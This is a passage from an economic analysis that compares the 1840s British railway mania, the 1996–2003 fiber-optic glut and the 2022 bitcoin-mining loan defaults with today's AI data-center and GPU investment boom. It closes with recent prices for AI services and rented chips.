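| 1845 | 1,717 in August, about 1,400 by the end of November | 2.4% | 2,441 | 293 |
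| 1846 | Roughly level | 5.2% | 3,036 | 595 |
| 1847 | Falling from January | 7.3% | 3,945 | 909 |
| 1848 | Falling | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,400 |
| 1849 | Falling | 4.2% | 6,032 | 687 |
| 1850 | 734 at the end of the year | 2.5% | 6,621 | 589 |
| 1851 | Index ends in 1850 | 1.8% | 6,890 | 269 |
| 1852 | Index ends in 1850 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 446 |

The railway network kept growing for years after share prices crashed. Spending peaked two years after share prices did, and the opening of new track peaked a year after that. More than nine-tenths of the track that companies added between the end of 1843 and the end of 1852 opened after 1845.

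### Growing traffic, shrinking dividends

Customers kept using the railways, and total revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, from £6.1 million to £12.7 million. But track grew faster than traffic. At the ten largest companies, receipts rose by 44 percent between 1847 and 1850 while mileage rose by 110 percent. Established lines had to pay dividends on much more capital, and by the end of 1850 the average dividend had fallen to 2.9 percent.

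Some of the new lines duplicated existing routes, and established companies built others mainly to keep rivals out. At the York and North Midland, one of Hudson's railways, lines authorized before the mania yielded 7.0 percent in 1849, while those authorized in 1845 yielded 0.6 percent and those authorized in 1846 yielded less than 0.1 percent. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners would probably have designed an even less efficient network, because most experts of the time misunderstood where demand would come from.

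Promoters also underestimated construction and running costs and overestimated revenue. Odlyzko (2012) reports in *The Railway Mania* that they promised a construction cost of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. They expected running costs to take 40 percent of revenue, which would leave £1,200, a return of 6 percent. Construction actually cost at least 50 percent more, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower, and running costs took half of revenue. A mile that cost £30,000 and brought in £1,300 a year would leave £650, a return of 2.2 percent, which is almost two-thirds below the forecast and less than a government bond paid.

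These returns were poor, but the railways still made profits and hardly any went bankrupt. Odlyzko thinks Britain as a whole probably gained, because users gained more from cheaper and faster travel than shareholders lost.

### Why building went on, and when it slowed

Once a company had spent most of the money for a line, finishing it was usually sensible, even if the line should never have been started. If the company building the disappointing mile above had already spent £20,000 of the £30,000, it would earn nothing if it stopped, but £650 a year if it spent the last £10,000, a 6.5 percent return on the new money. Odlyzko writes that shareholders in 1850 had no enthusiasm for more spending but preferred a small return to none.

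Plans that had not got far were easier to drop. Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, and the network grew by about 5,300 miles between the end of 1843 and the end of 1852. So companies had abandoned or put off a little under half of the new mileage. (Odlyzko says they built about 60 percent of almost 12,000 miles, but that total appears to include the 2,000 miles or so already open before the mania.)

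New authorizations fell first, to 1,354 miles in 1847, 371 in 1848 and 8 in 1850. Spending took longer to fall. By 1850 it was back to its 1845 level of £13.1 million, 70 percent below its 1847 peak. It stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year for the rest of the decade, still about twice what companies had spent in 1843 or 1844. The network kept growing, but by 4 percent in 1851, compared with 35 percent in 1848. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022), the next great wave came in that decade, added about as much track as the 1840s mania, and was partly due to new financial devices and opaque accounting.

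### Were the investors irrational?

Promoters estimated traffic one line at a time, and each estimate could look plausible. But Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846, public information was enough to show that all the lines together could not earn what investors hoped for. The science writer Dionysius Lardner made the essential point in a widely read survey that October, but investors carried on. Odlyzko calls this a "collective hallucination".

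Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but rational. He compared established railways with large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. Based on current dividends alone, the railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he allowed for actual dividend growth over the next two years, they looked overpriced in none of them, but when he allowed for six years, they looked overpriced in 41. Investors seem to have foreseen about two years of dividends correctly but missed the fall that followed.

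Most of the investors were not novices either. Campbell and Turner examined the subscription lists for new railway shares and found that merchants had pledged 31 percent of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stock examples of naive investors, had pledged 1.2 percent. The top 1 percent of investors had pledged almost a third. An older theory, which *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) discusses, holds that wealthy Londoners set out to swindle the provincial middle class. Campbell and Turner found little support for this kind of theory, since railway insiders invested heavily themselves and did no better than other experienced investors.

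Campbell shows that the share prices of operating railways made sense to an investor looking two years ahead. But new lines took several years to plan and build, so the competition that investors were funding would arrive soon after those two years. Whether it was rational to ignore that competition depends on how easy it was to foresee. Campbell points out that nobody in early 1845 could know how many lines Parliament would approve, or that the harvest would fail. That is a decent excuse for buying in the summer of 1845, but a much weaker one for buying after the 1846 session, when Parliament's approvals were public.

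### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies' commitments could keep construction going after investors change their minds, as the calls on railway shareholders did. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion are the obvious example. But thousands of mostly well-off people owed the calls, and a railway could survive if some of them failed to pay. A data center may depend on one tenant, so a single default could do far more damage. Hyperscalers' commitments are safer because these companies have other income to pay them from.

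Data center owners probably have less reason than railway companies did to finish what they start. By the time a railway company reconsidered a line, it had already spent most of the line's cost. Chips are often more than half the cost of a data center and are installed near the end, so an owner who isn't bound by a purchase contract can complete the building and leave it partly empty.

Overbuilding could hurt AI investors in much the same way, even with demand growing fast, and the harm might spread further. A duplicate railway line between two towns took traffic mainly from the line beside it, but a GPU in Texas can do many of the same jobs as one in Ohio, so too many chips in either state can lower rental prices in both.

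The big difference between railways and AI computing is how long the assets last. In Odlyzko's figures, railway revenue per mile didn't return to its 1845 level until 1856, but the track was still usable then. Few GPUs from a similar boom would still be earning anything after 11 years. Because track lasts, the rail network also kept growing on less than a quarter of peak spending. If chips last five years, owners have to replace about a fifth of a steady stock each year just to stop total compute from shrinking.

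British railways cost an average of about £35,000 a mile to build in both 1845 and 1851, so a newcomer could not undercut an existing line by building the same thing for much less. Owners of GPUs do face that threat, because newer chips do more work per dollar. But cheaper computing also softens the effect of a slump on total capacity. If the price of compute has halved since the peak, a company can halve its spending and still add as much capacity as it did then.

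## The optical-fiber glut, 1996–2003

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light, and one cable can hold hundreds of them. Between 1996 and 2000, American telecom companies more than doubled the length of the country's fiber-optic routes, from 143,000 to 320,000 miles, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. By September 2002, most companies that specialized in carrying data between cities had filed for bankruptcy. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year from 1997 on and grew almost as fast through the bust, so a lack of growth did not cause the bankruptcies.

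### Ten national networks

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to newcomers and gave them cheap access to the established companies' lines. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* reports two views of the law's effects. Robert Atkinson and Eli Noam of Columbia University argued that a single set of national rules reassured investors, who then supplied cheap capital. Solveig Singleton, a policy analyst, thought many newcomers expected regulators to protect them from failure. Either view could explain the rush into local service, but the worst overbuilding was on long-distance routes, where four companies already had national networks in 1990.

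By 2000 there were ten. Doms points out that one network reaching twenty cities is worth more than two that reach ten each, so every newcomer planned a large network and hoped to finish first. Chicago and Minneapolis each ended up with twenty long-distance carriers, up from about five in 1990. In Washington, so many companies were digging up the same streets that the mayor imposed a moratorium on new trenches.

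Much of the money was borrowed. American telecom companies issued more than $500 billion in bonds between 1996 and 2001, according to *AI Capex in Historical Context* (2026). *The Capex Cycle* (2026) reports that telecom's share of new high-yield bonds, the kind that risky borrowers issue, rose from about 15 percent in 1997 to nearly half in 2000. A fiber company that had spent its last loan had to borrow again, whereas the railways of the 1840s could call on their shareholders for more money.

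### The hundred-day claim

Lenders and builders had heard that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would mean growth of about 12.5 times a year. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. WorldCom was the only source for the government reports. In 2000 the head of Level 3, one of the new carriers, was still telling financial analysts that such growth would outrun the country's supply of fiber.

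Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the public. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million times. Each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

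Part of the error was mistaking capacity for traffic. Dreazen reported that UUNet routinely counted the two together, and WorldCom later said that its number had referred to the capacity of its own network. This mistake is dangerous in a building boom because every company's construction then looks like evidence of demand. People can make a similar mistake about AI. The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026) cites a 2018 OpenAI analysis as showing that demand for compute doubled every 3.4 months, but that analysis tracked how much compute developers chose to use in the largest training runs, not how much customers paid for.

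Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, failed even though it had correctly forecast that traffic would double about once a year. It had also assumed, wrongly, that rivals would struggle to get the special fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, thinks that this mistake and the company's expansion on land caused its failure.

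### More data through the same glass

Before 1996, a fiber carried one beam of light. Engineers then developed dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colors of light through a fiber at once, each with its own stream of data. A leading system carried 8 channels and 20 gigabits per second in 1996, and 160 channels and 400 gigabits per second in 2000. Owners could upgrade a route without digging by buying new electronics and optical equipment.

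Suppose that a route has ten fibers, all full. Traffic doubles every year, and new equipment triples what each fiber can carry.

| Year | Traffic | Capacity of one fiber | Fibers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | 400 | 90 | 5 |
| 3 | 800 | 270 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 810 | 2 |

After four years, traffic is 16 times as large, and two of the original fibers can carry it. If companies have meanwhile increased the number of fibers fivefold, to 50, they need only 4 percent of them. But if traffic had doubled every hundred days, they would need about 3,000 fibers, so anyone who believed that claim had good reason to keep laying more.

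The assumptions in the table are close to the estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002). Odlyzko estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American long-distance companies increased the total amount of fiber fivefold, and better equipment increased what each fiber could carry about 100 times. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500 times. Doms gives a slower rate of growth, 20 times between 1996 and 2000. At that rate, the route in the example would still need only eight of its ten fibers after four years.

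Demand for long-distance capacity grew only about four times over the same period, by Odlyzko's estimate, even though internet traffic grew about 16 times. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth, and was doubling each year. Private data lines and similar services took 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year, and telephone calls took the other 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent. If those rates held for four years, the total would grow by a factor of

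0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

The industry greatly overestimated the growth of the internet, then mistakenly applied that growth rate to the whole network.

### Prices, revenue and bankruptcy

A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography reported by Gerena. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark 2002) reports that prices between major cities in the United States and Europe fell by about 70 percent a year for three years, until they were at or below cost.

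Doubling traffic could not make up for falling prices. If a carrier sells twice as much capacity at a third of the price, its revenue falls by a third, while the interest on its debt stays the same. A carrier whose cable is already in the ground can also serve one more customer at little extra cost, so it gains from almost any sale. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) describes newcomers with heavy debts and too few customers who set prices to win the next sale.

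The carriers were competing for a small market. Odlyzko estimated in 2002 that carrying all the traffic on American internet backbones would cost about $2 billion a year at the prices of the time. Fordahl puts spending on fiber networks over the previous five years at about $90 billion. The carriers also sold private lines and telephone calls, but many newcomers offered little except data transport.

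Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. It listed assets of $22.4 billion, but that figure largely reflected what it had paid for them, and nobody would pay that much for its cables by then. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had booked more than $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which made its profits look larger. That February, Fordahl had listed WorldCom among the carriers that had an advantage because they already had long-distance customers. According to the World Bank, 23 telecom companies went bankrupt in all.

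### How much of the fiber was in use?

People who write about the glut usually say that 2.7 or 5 percent of the fiber was in use. These and other estimates come from different places and measure different things:

- 2.7 percent: Dreazen attributed this to TeleGeography in September 2002, as the share of fiber installed in the United States that was "actually being used". He did not say whether this meant strands or capacity. The World Bank's 2026 figure is the same one, taken from Dreazen.
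- 5 percent: Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* gave this in 2001 as the share of fiber in the ground that was active, and named no source. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported an estimate that 95 percent of the cable laid in the boom was dark, meaning unused. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) mentions a 95 percent claim about long-distance fiber in Oregon alone.
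- Less than 9 percent: Fordahl took this from the bank Merrill Lynch, which was estimating use of fiber worldwide.
- 10 percent: TeleGeography gave Laser Focus World this estimate of the fibers that carried any traffic. Only 10 percent of the channels on those fibers were lit, so about 1 percent of the potential capacity was in use.
- 22 percent: The consulting firm TeleChoice found that carriers had lit about 150 of the average 690 fibers on each of 22 major American routes, as Channel Futures (2001) reported.

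The 5 percent figure has no clear origin. The 2.7 percent figure comes from a firm that studied the market, but the same firm also gave a figure of 10 percent, which suggests that the 2.7 percent was not a simple count of strands.

None of these numbers measures waste very well. Fiber is cheap compared with digging trenches, so it made sense to put as many as 432 strands in a cable and leave most of them unused for years. Such low use would be a disaster for the owner of a GPU data center, because chips are most of the cost.

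Bandwidth prices kept falling, which suggests there was a general glut. TeleGeography's research director later told Wired that long-distance bandwidth had become more than 90 percent cheaper in four years. TeleChoice argued that there was no general glut, since 14 of the 22 routes were already carrying at least their ideal load. Prices are better evidence than those loads, because TeleChoice measured load against lit capacity, which owners could expand by adding equipment to fibers they already had.

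### Equipment makers that lent to their customers

In vendor financing, the company that sells equipment lends its customer the money to buy it. Suppose a manufacturer spends $60 million to make equipment and sells it for $100 million, all on credit. It can report a profit of $40 million at once, although it has received no cash. If the customer goes bankrupt and repays only $20 million, the manufacturer has lost $40 million on the sale. It has also lost a customer, and it may have enlarged its factories because that customer's orders looked like demand.

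According to *The Capex Cycle*, Lucent had made about $8.1 billion of such commitments, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. The whole industry had committed perhaps $25 billion to $33 billion by late 2000, equal to a fifth to a quarter of what telecom carriers spent on all their networks that year. These sums include money that the manufacturers had promised but not yet lent.

This lending failed because the borrowers were also the customers. When the carriers could no longer borrow, they stopped repaying old loans and stopped placing new orders at about the same time. American companies' spending on communications equipment fell by 21 percent in 2001 and another 10 percent in 2002. Lucent suffered steep losses and eventually merged into the French company Alcatel. Nortel, once worth about $398 billion, went bankrupt in 2009.

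The loans made both companies' losses worse but probably weren't the main cause. Nortel's commitments were small for a company of its size, and it survived for years after the bust. Suppliers that were not among the big lenders also suffered badly. Corning, the largest maker of fiber, idled plants and laid off 12,000 workers. A chip maker that finances its customers, as Nvidia has, likewise risks both lost sales and unpaid loans in a slump, but it would lose sales even if it had lent nothing.

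### Investment fell and traffic grew

The table combines Doms's figures for capital spending by publicly traded carriers with traffic and revenue estimates from Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| Year | Carriers' capital spending | US internet backbone traffic in December (terabytes) | US telecom revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $47 billion | No estimate | $190 billion |
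| 2000 | $121 billion | 20,000–35,000 | $293 billion |
| 2001 | About $91 billion | 40,000–70,000 | $302 billion |
| 2002 | $49 billion | 80,000–140,000 | $294 billion |
| 2003 | Over $55 billion | 140,000–250,000 | About $300 billion |

Between 2000 and 2003, traffic grew about sevenfold while yearly investment fell by more than half. The industry's revenue held up because most of it came from telephone calls. The collapse mainly affected companies that had borrowed to carry data over long distances, and their suppliers.

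Traffic could keep growing because the boom had left a large reserve of unused capacity. Carriers could light dark fibers or add channels, even one at a time, to fibers already lit. Owners of transatlantic cables had lit 2.7 of a potential 12.3 terabits per second. Compute has no comparable reserve if the existing GPUs are already busy. Developers can get more out of each chip by improving their software, somewhat as carriers got more out of each fiber with new optical equipment, but they can't count on a hundredfold gain in four years. A fall in GPU purchases would therefore probably slow compute growth much sooner than the telecom bust slowed traffic growth.

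New building stayed low for most of a decade. *AI Capex in Historical Context* puts average spending on broadband networks at $65.8 billion a year between 2002 and 2008, a little over half of what carriers had spent at the peak. According to Noam (2006), the industry stabilized in 2004, but spending did not return to boom levels. Even so, carriers invested slightly more in 2002 than in 1995, so spending, as with the railways, fell steeply from its peak but not below its pre-boom level.

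### What the bust left behind

People often say that bubbles ruin investors but leave useful infrastructure. In the fiber glut, investors' losses could be nearly total. A transatlantic cable owned by the Canadian company 360networks cost $850 million to build and sold for $18 million, or about two cents on the dollar. Its lit capacity was almost three times the average internet traffic across the Atlantic. Bondholders of bankrupt telecom companies did better, recovering a little over 20 cents on the dollar on average, according to *AI Capex in Historical Context*.

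Sales like this also discouraged new construction. The 360networks cable cost $10 million a year to run. An owner who wanted a 10 percent return on $850 million would need yearly revenue of $95 million. One who had paid $18 million would need less than $12 million, and could undercut anyone who built a new cable at the old cost. Dreazen expected carriers to undercut their rivals too once bankruptcy had freed them of debt, and thought they might drive more of those rivals out of business. He also thought it would be almost impossible for any new fiber company to raise money.

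The buyers were mostly companies with cash. Level 3 survived a fall of more than 95 percent in its share price. A group led by the investor Warren Buffett then invested $500 million in the company, which began using the money to buy weaker rivals. Smaller companies benefited without buying a network. US LEC, a local carrier in North Carolina, leased cheap long-distance capacity and built its own lines only when it had enough customers to fill them.

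It is harder to say how much of the fiber ever became useful. *The Capex Cycle* says that the cables "were eventually used", and *AI Capex in Historical Context* reports that about 85 percent of strands were still dark in late 2005 and that most of the excess was gone by 2010. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that much of the fiber from around 2000 never carried traffic because better fiber came on the market, but he said he would welcome solid data from even one large carrier. Network engineers who replied to him in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* disagreed about whether the old fiber was still usable. One knew of a city that was abandoning it, and another said that the vast majority was a standard type that should still work.

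The empty conduits have stayed useful longer than the fiber. Carriers often buried four conduits and pulled fiber through only one, and some later used the spares for newer fiber. Much of the conduit that Level 3, WilTel and Qwest laid now belongs to one company, Lumen. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* describes how Lumen is using it 25 years later to expand its network for AI customers, although it still needs new conduit on 55 more routes.

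In an AI bust, the buildings and power connections would most resemble those conduits, since a later owner could use them for new chips. If demand took until the end of the decade to catch up, as it did with fiber, most of the old chips would be obsolete by then.

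## Loans on bitcoin-mining machines, 2021–2023

Bitcoin miners are companies that earn new bitcoins by running specialized computers to process transactions on the bitcoin network. In 2021 and early 2022, many miners borrowed to buy machines and pledged those machines as collateral. In 2022, bitcoin lost 65 percent of its value, new mining machines lost 85 percent, and several large miners stopped paying their lenders. These loans are the closest precedent for loans against GPUs, because the collateral was also computing hardware that faster models were making obsolete.

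### What a mining machine earns

Mining machines compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the owner of the machine that succeeds gets a fixed reward, which was 6.25 bitcoins at the time. A machine succeeds about 144 times a day, according to *Declaration of Michael Bros in Support of the Debtors’ Chapter 11 Petitions* (Bros, 2022), a sworn statement by an executive of the miner Core Scientific. The whole network therefore earned about 900 bitcoins a day, however many machines were running.

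Miners measure a machine's speed in terahashes per second, or trillions of guesses per second. Each terahash of speed earned, per day,

900 × price of one bitcoin ÷ total terahashes on the network

In late December 2022, bitcoin cost about $16,800 and the network ran at about 250 million terahashes per second, so each terahash per second of capacity earned 6 cents a day, down from 25 cents on January 1. Most of the drop came from bitcoin's lower price. But Harper, Mellerud and colleagues (2023), in *Hashrate Index 2022 Year In Review*, found that the network had also grown by 41 percent during the year, which shrank each machine's share of the rewards.

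### How the loans went bad

Harper and colleagues modeled a loan for 75 percent of a machine's price, at 15 percent interest, with the principal due in equal parts over 18 months. The table applies those terms to a machine bought at the start of 2022. The machine runs at 100 terahashes per second and uses $3.90 of electricity a day, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | January 1, 2022 | End of December 2022 |
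|---|---|---|
| Daily income | $24.69 | $6.00 |
| Daily income after electricity | $20.79 | $2.10 |
| Price of the machine | $10,104 | $1,488 |
| Debt, if the borrower pays on time | $7,578 | $2,526 |

At January's rates the machine earned about $620 a month after electricity, enough to cover the first loan payment of about $510. By December it earned $63 a month, while the payment was still about $455. Even a borrower who had made every payment owed $1,000 more than the machine was worth. The loan's 18-month term was also much shorter than that of a typical private-credit loan to an AI-related company.

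In June 2022, Bloomberg's *Almost 4 billion in bitcoin miner loans are coming under stress* described how miners' and lenders' responses to the trouble might make it worse. Miners would sell bitcoins to make their loan payments, which would lower the price of bitcoin and therefore their income. Lenders would seize and resell the machines of miners who defaulted, which would lower the value of the collateral behind every other loan.

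Both kinds of selling took place, but they probably explain only a small part of the fall in price. In the table, the machine's income after electricity fell by 90 percent and its price by 85 percent. Buyers would have cut their offers by about that much even if nobody had been forced to sell. Harper and colleagues estimate that sellers who had to sell a large batch at once usually got 10 to 25 percent less than the market price. That discount hurts a lender, but it is small compared with a fall of 85 percent.

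Galaxy, a crypto company that made such loans, thinks a glut of machines also lowered their market price. K33's *ASIC prices haven’t been lower since January 2021* (2022) reports that machine prices had plunged before, in the summer of 2021, when China banned mining and Chinese machines flooded the market, and that they recovered by November. Miners also sold bitcoins, but this had less effect on the price of bitcoin. Publicly traded miners sold 14,024 bitcoins in June 2022, more than three times what they mined that month, but by Galaxy's figures about 13.8 million changed hands in an average month later that year.

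### How much lenders had at stake

News reports usually put machine-backed lending at up to $4 billion, an estimate from Ethan Vera, a co-founder of the mining-services company Luxor and one of Harper's co-authors. Their review gives a range of $2 billion to $4 billion. Publicly traded miners announced 50 such loans between 2020 and 2022, worth $1.35 billion. The rest of the estimate is a guess about private companies, which had about three-quarters of the network's computing power and disclosed few of their loans, according to Arkansas Online's *Crypto lenders face miner defaults*.

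Competition among lenders had let miners dictate many of the terms, and often the lender could seize only the machines. Galaxy adds that the loans had no clause allowing lenders to demand more money as the machines lost value. This spared miners some forced sales early in the year but left lenders with larger losses when miners defaulted.

Harper and colleagues counted $227 million to $238 million of known defaults by publicly traded miners, and Galaxy counted $277 million. The machines securing the loans in Galaxy's total ran at 11.59 exahashes per second (an exahash is a million terahashes), or about 5 percent of the network. The miners therefore owed about $24 per terahash, while the price of new machines was falling toward $15. Lenders who sold the machines at the end of the year would have recovered at most about 60 cents on the dollar.

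### Stronghold, Core Scientific and Compute North

Stronghold Digital Mining burns waste coal in Pennsylvania to power its machines. Tully (2022) reported in *For the company behind one of last year's buzziest crypto IPOs* that it owed $67 million on 26,000 of them to NYDIG, one of the largest lenders. By August 2022 the same machines cost less than $50 million to buy. NYDIG had no claim on Stronghold's other assets, so Stronghold returned the machines to cancel the debt. The company then sold most of its electricity to the grid and kept the empty slots to fill with cheaper machines later. ForkLog's *Stronghold trims mining capacity and debt burden* puts the computing power of the returned machines at 2.6 exahashes per second, a little over 1 percent of the network's total.

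Vera thought that other miners with cash in the bank might also default because their remaining payments came to more than the machines were worth. With loans like these, lenders face the risk that borrowers who can pay may choose not to, as well as the risk of bankruptcy.

Core Scientific, the largest publicly traded miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 with about $4 million left. It owed about $275 million on equipment, and Bros estimated for the company that the collateral was worth $90 million or less, at most about a third of the debt. The company had a reason to estimate low, because in bankruptcy a lender's claim on collateral is limited to the collateral's value. One equipment lender's demand for immediate repayment automatically put Core Scientific in default on more than $550 million of other notes. The company also faced more than $200 million in construction commitments,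 higher electricity prices, and the bankruptcy of a large customer.

NYDIG took back 27,403 machines from Core Scientific in exchange for canceling a $38.6 million loan. ABI's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm Sends 27,403 Mining Machines to Lender NYDIG* reports that the machines were worth about $25 million. Yet this had been one of Core Scientific's safer loans, with about $1,400 of debt per machine, while the investment firm Barings was owed about $4,800 per machine. NYDIG had made about $378 million of machine loans in all, more than a quarter of it to Stronghold and Core Scientific.

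Compute North did not depend on machine prices in the same way, because it rented space and electricity to other miners. Its contracts fixed what customers paid for power, so it lost money when its own power costs rose. According to The Block's *Compute North's CFO details the firm's collapse amid first-day filings*, the investment firm Generate Capital agreed in February 2022 to lend the company up to $300 million, then took control of parts of the business in July. Compute North filed for bankruptcy that September. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Latest Casualty Is Data Center Firm Compute North* (2022) reported debts of "as much as $500 million", but Herrick's *Cryptocurrency mining data center files for chapter 11 amid crypto recession* gives firmer figures of $209.7 million owed to secured creditors and $18.4 million to unsecured ones.

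Compute North covered all of its secured debt by selling assets or handing over collateral, and creditors wanted its sites most. Lenders with a claim on buildings and power connections therefore did much better than those with a claim on machines.

### Did the network shrink?

The bitcoin network kept growing through the defaults. In the table, the figures for its computing power and the income figure for January 1 come from Harper and colleagues. The other income figures come from Galaxy.

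| Quarter | Daily income per terahash | Network computing power (exahashes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 25 cents on January 1, 2022 | 171 |
| First quarter of 2022 | 19 cents | 204 |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 14 cents | 217 |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 9 cents | 235 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 6 cents at the end of the year | 243 |

The bitcoin network grew by only 18 percent in 2021 because China banned mining. Coinbase's *Bitcoin hashrate trends* puts growth in 2022 at about 50 percent, even higher than Harper and colleagues' estimate.

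Bitcoin's computing power fell 17.6 percent over the summer of 2022, from a peak of 233 exahashes per second to a low of 192, a dip that doesn't show up in quarterly figures. Some miners had become unprofitable, but Harper and colleagues put more of the blame on heat waves, which forced miners in hot regions to switch off. The network was growing again by the end of August and reached a new peak of about 264 in November. A winter storm in December briefly took as much as 40 percent of it offline, and it ended the year about 4 percent below the November peak. By late 2025 it had passed 1,000 exahashes per second, about four times its level at the end of 2022.

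### Why the machines kept running

At the end of 2022, a common model of mining machine still earned $92 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and miners typically paid $50 to $60 for that electricity. A borrower's bankruptcy did not change that margin, so a lender who seized such a machine could make money by running it.

Several lenders took over mining machines or bought mining sites. In December 2022 NYDIG agreed to take over machines from the miner Greenidge and pay Greenidge to run them, according to ABI's *As Loan Defaults Surge, Crypto Lenders Plug In Miners’ Repossessed Bitcoin Rigs*. The lender Foundry bought two of Compute North's sites, and Galaxy bought one from the miner Argo. Core Scientific kept operating during its bankruptcy, and the computing power of its own machines rose from 14.4 exahashes per second at the end of 2022 to 16.9 a year later. According to its law firm, Weil,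 its reorganization plan cut its debt by $400 million by turning lenders into shareholders.

Even when the bitcoin network's computing power was close to its record, a broker told Arkansas Online that there were "just tons of machines sitting unused everywhere." Space and cheap power were scarce, and newer machines did more computing with the same amount of each.

The growth also came largely from decisions that miners had made before the crash. At the end of 2021, publicly traded miners had machines on order for 2022 with a combined computing power of more than 100 exahashes per second, about 60 percent of the whole network's at the time. Galaxy estimates that they installed only about a third of these machines. Fundraising also fell sharply. Harper and colleagues found that publicly traded miners raised about $900 million in the second quarter and $33 million in the third, while Galaxy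 puts the third-quarter figure at just under $250 million. The crash therefore cut building sharply compared with miners' plans, even though total computing power kept rising.

### Where the comparison with GPUs breaks down

The bitcoin network pays every machine that is switched on, whereas a GPU earns nothing until a customer rents it, even under a new owner. Miners also automatically earn a larger share of the rewards when others quit. When 17.6 percent of the network went offline in the summer of 2022, each remaining machine's share rose by about 21 percent. However, adding mining machines doesn't produce more bitcoins, while lower prices for AI may lead customers to buy more of it.

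The loans were also small in total. Even the highest estimate, $4 billion, is about a ninth of the $35 billion that Chicago Booth counts in loans to specialist compute providers. BlockFi and Celsius, two of the mining lenders, went bankrupt in 2022, but BlockFi attributed its failure partly to its links with the collapsed crypto exchange FTX, and mining loans were only part of its lending. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether larger losses on GPU loans would spread.

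Bitcoin-mining machines can do only one job, which makes them worse collateral than GPUs. Ethereum's switch away from mining in September 2022 is a rough test of how much this matters. Until then, people used GPUs to mine ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, and this brought in almost as much revenue that year as bitcoin mining. A popular Nvidia gaming card still sold for $871 in November, only 9 percent less than in August, and the miners Hut 8 and Hive moved some of their GPUs to other kinds of computing. Buyers had long known that the switch was coming, so some of the fall in price may have happened before August. Other uses would also protect data-center GPUs less if demand for AI fell, since most of them are used for AI.

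Miners' other assets turned out to be worth more than their machines. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* that Core Scientific now gets about 92 percent of its revenue from renting space to AI customers, mostly to a single tenant, and plans to stop mining by the end of 2026. Hut 8 and TeraWulf have also signed large AI leases.

This shift has helped cause a long decline in the bitcoin network's computing power, which the defaults of 2022 did not. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the network shrank from more than 1,000 exahashes per second in late 2025 to about 868 by late July 2026, as miners redirected electricity to AI data centers and shut down unprofitable machines. That decline had lasted more than nine months, compared with a single summer in 2022.

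## Prices of AI services and rented chips, 2023–2026

Between late August and late November 2026, Anthropic's prices per token (a short piece of text, the usual billing unit) fell by 49 percent, while the rent for an Nvidia B200, a chip that runs AI services, rose by 48 percent, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Someone who looked only at token prices might expect a bust, even though the rising rents could suggest a shortage of chips. Lenders also need to know the resale price of a used GPU, which can fall even while its rent is steady.

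### What a fixed level of ability costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

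The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

The average customer's bill doesn't necessarily fall 13-fold, because many customers switch to better models. Someone who spent 30 cents on a science question in early 2025 may now spend the same amount on a task that no model could do then.

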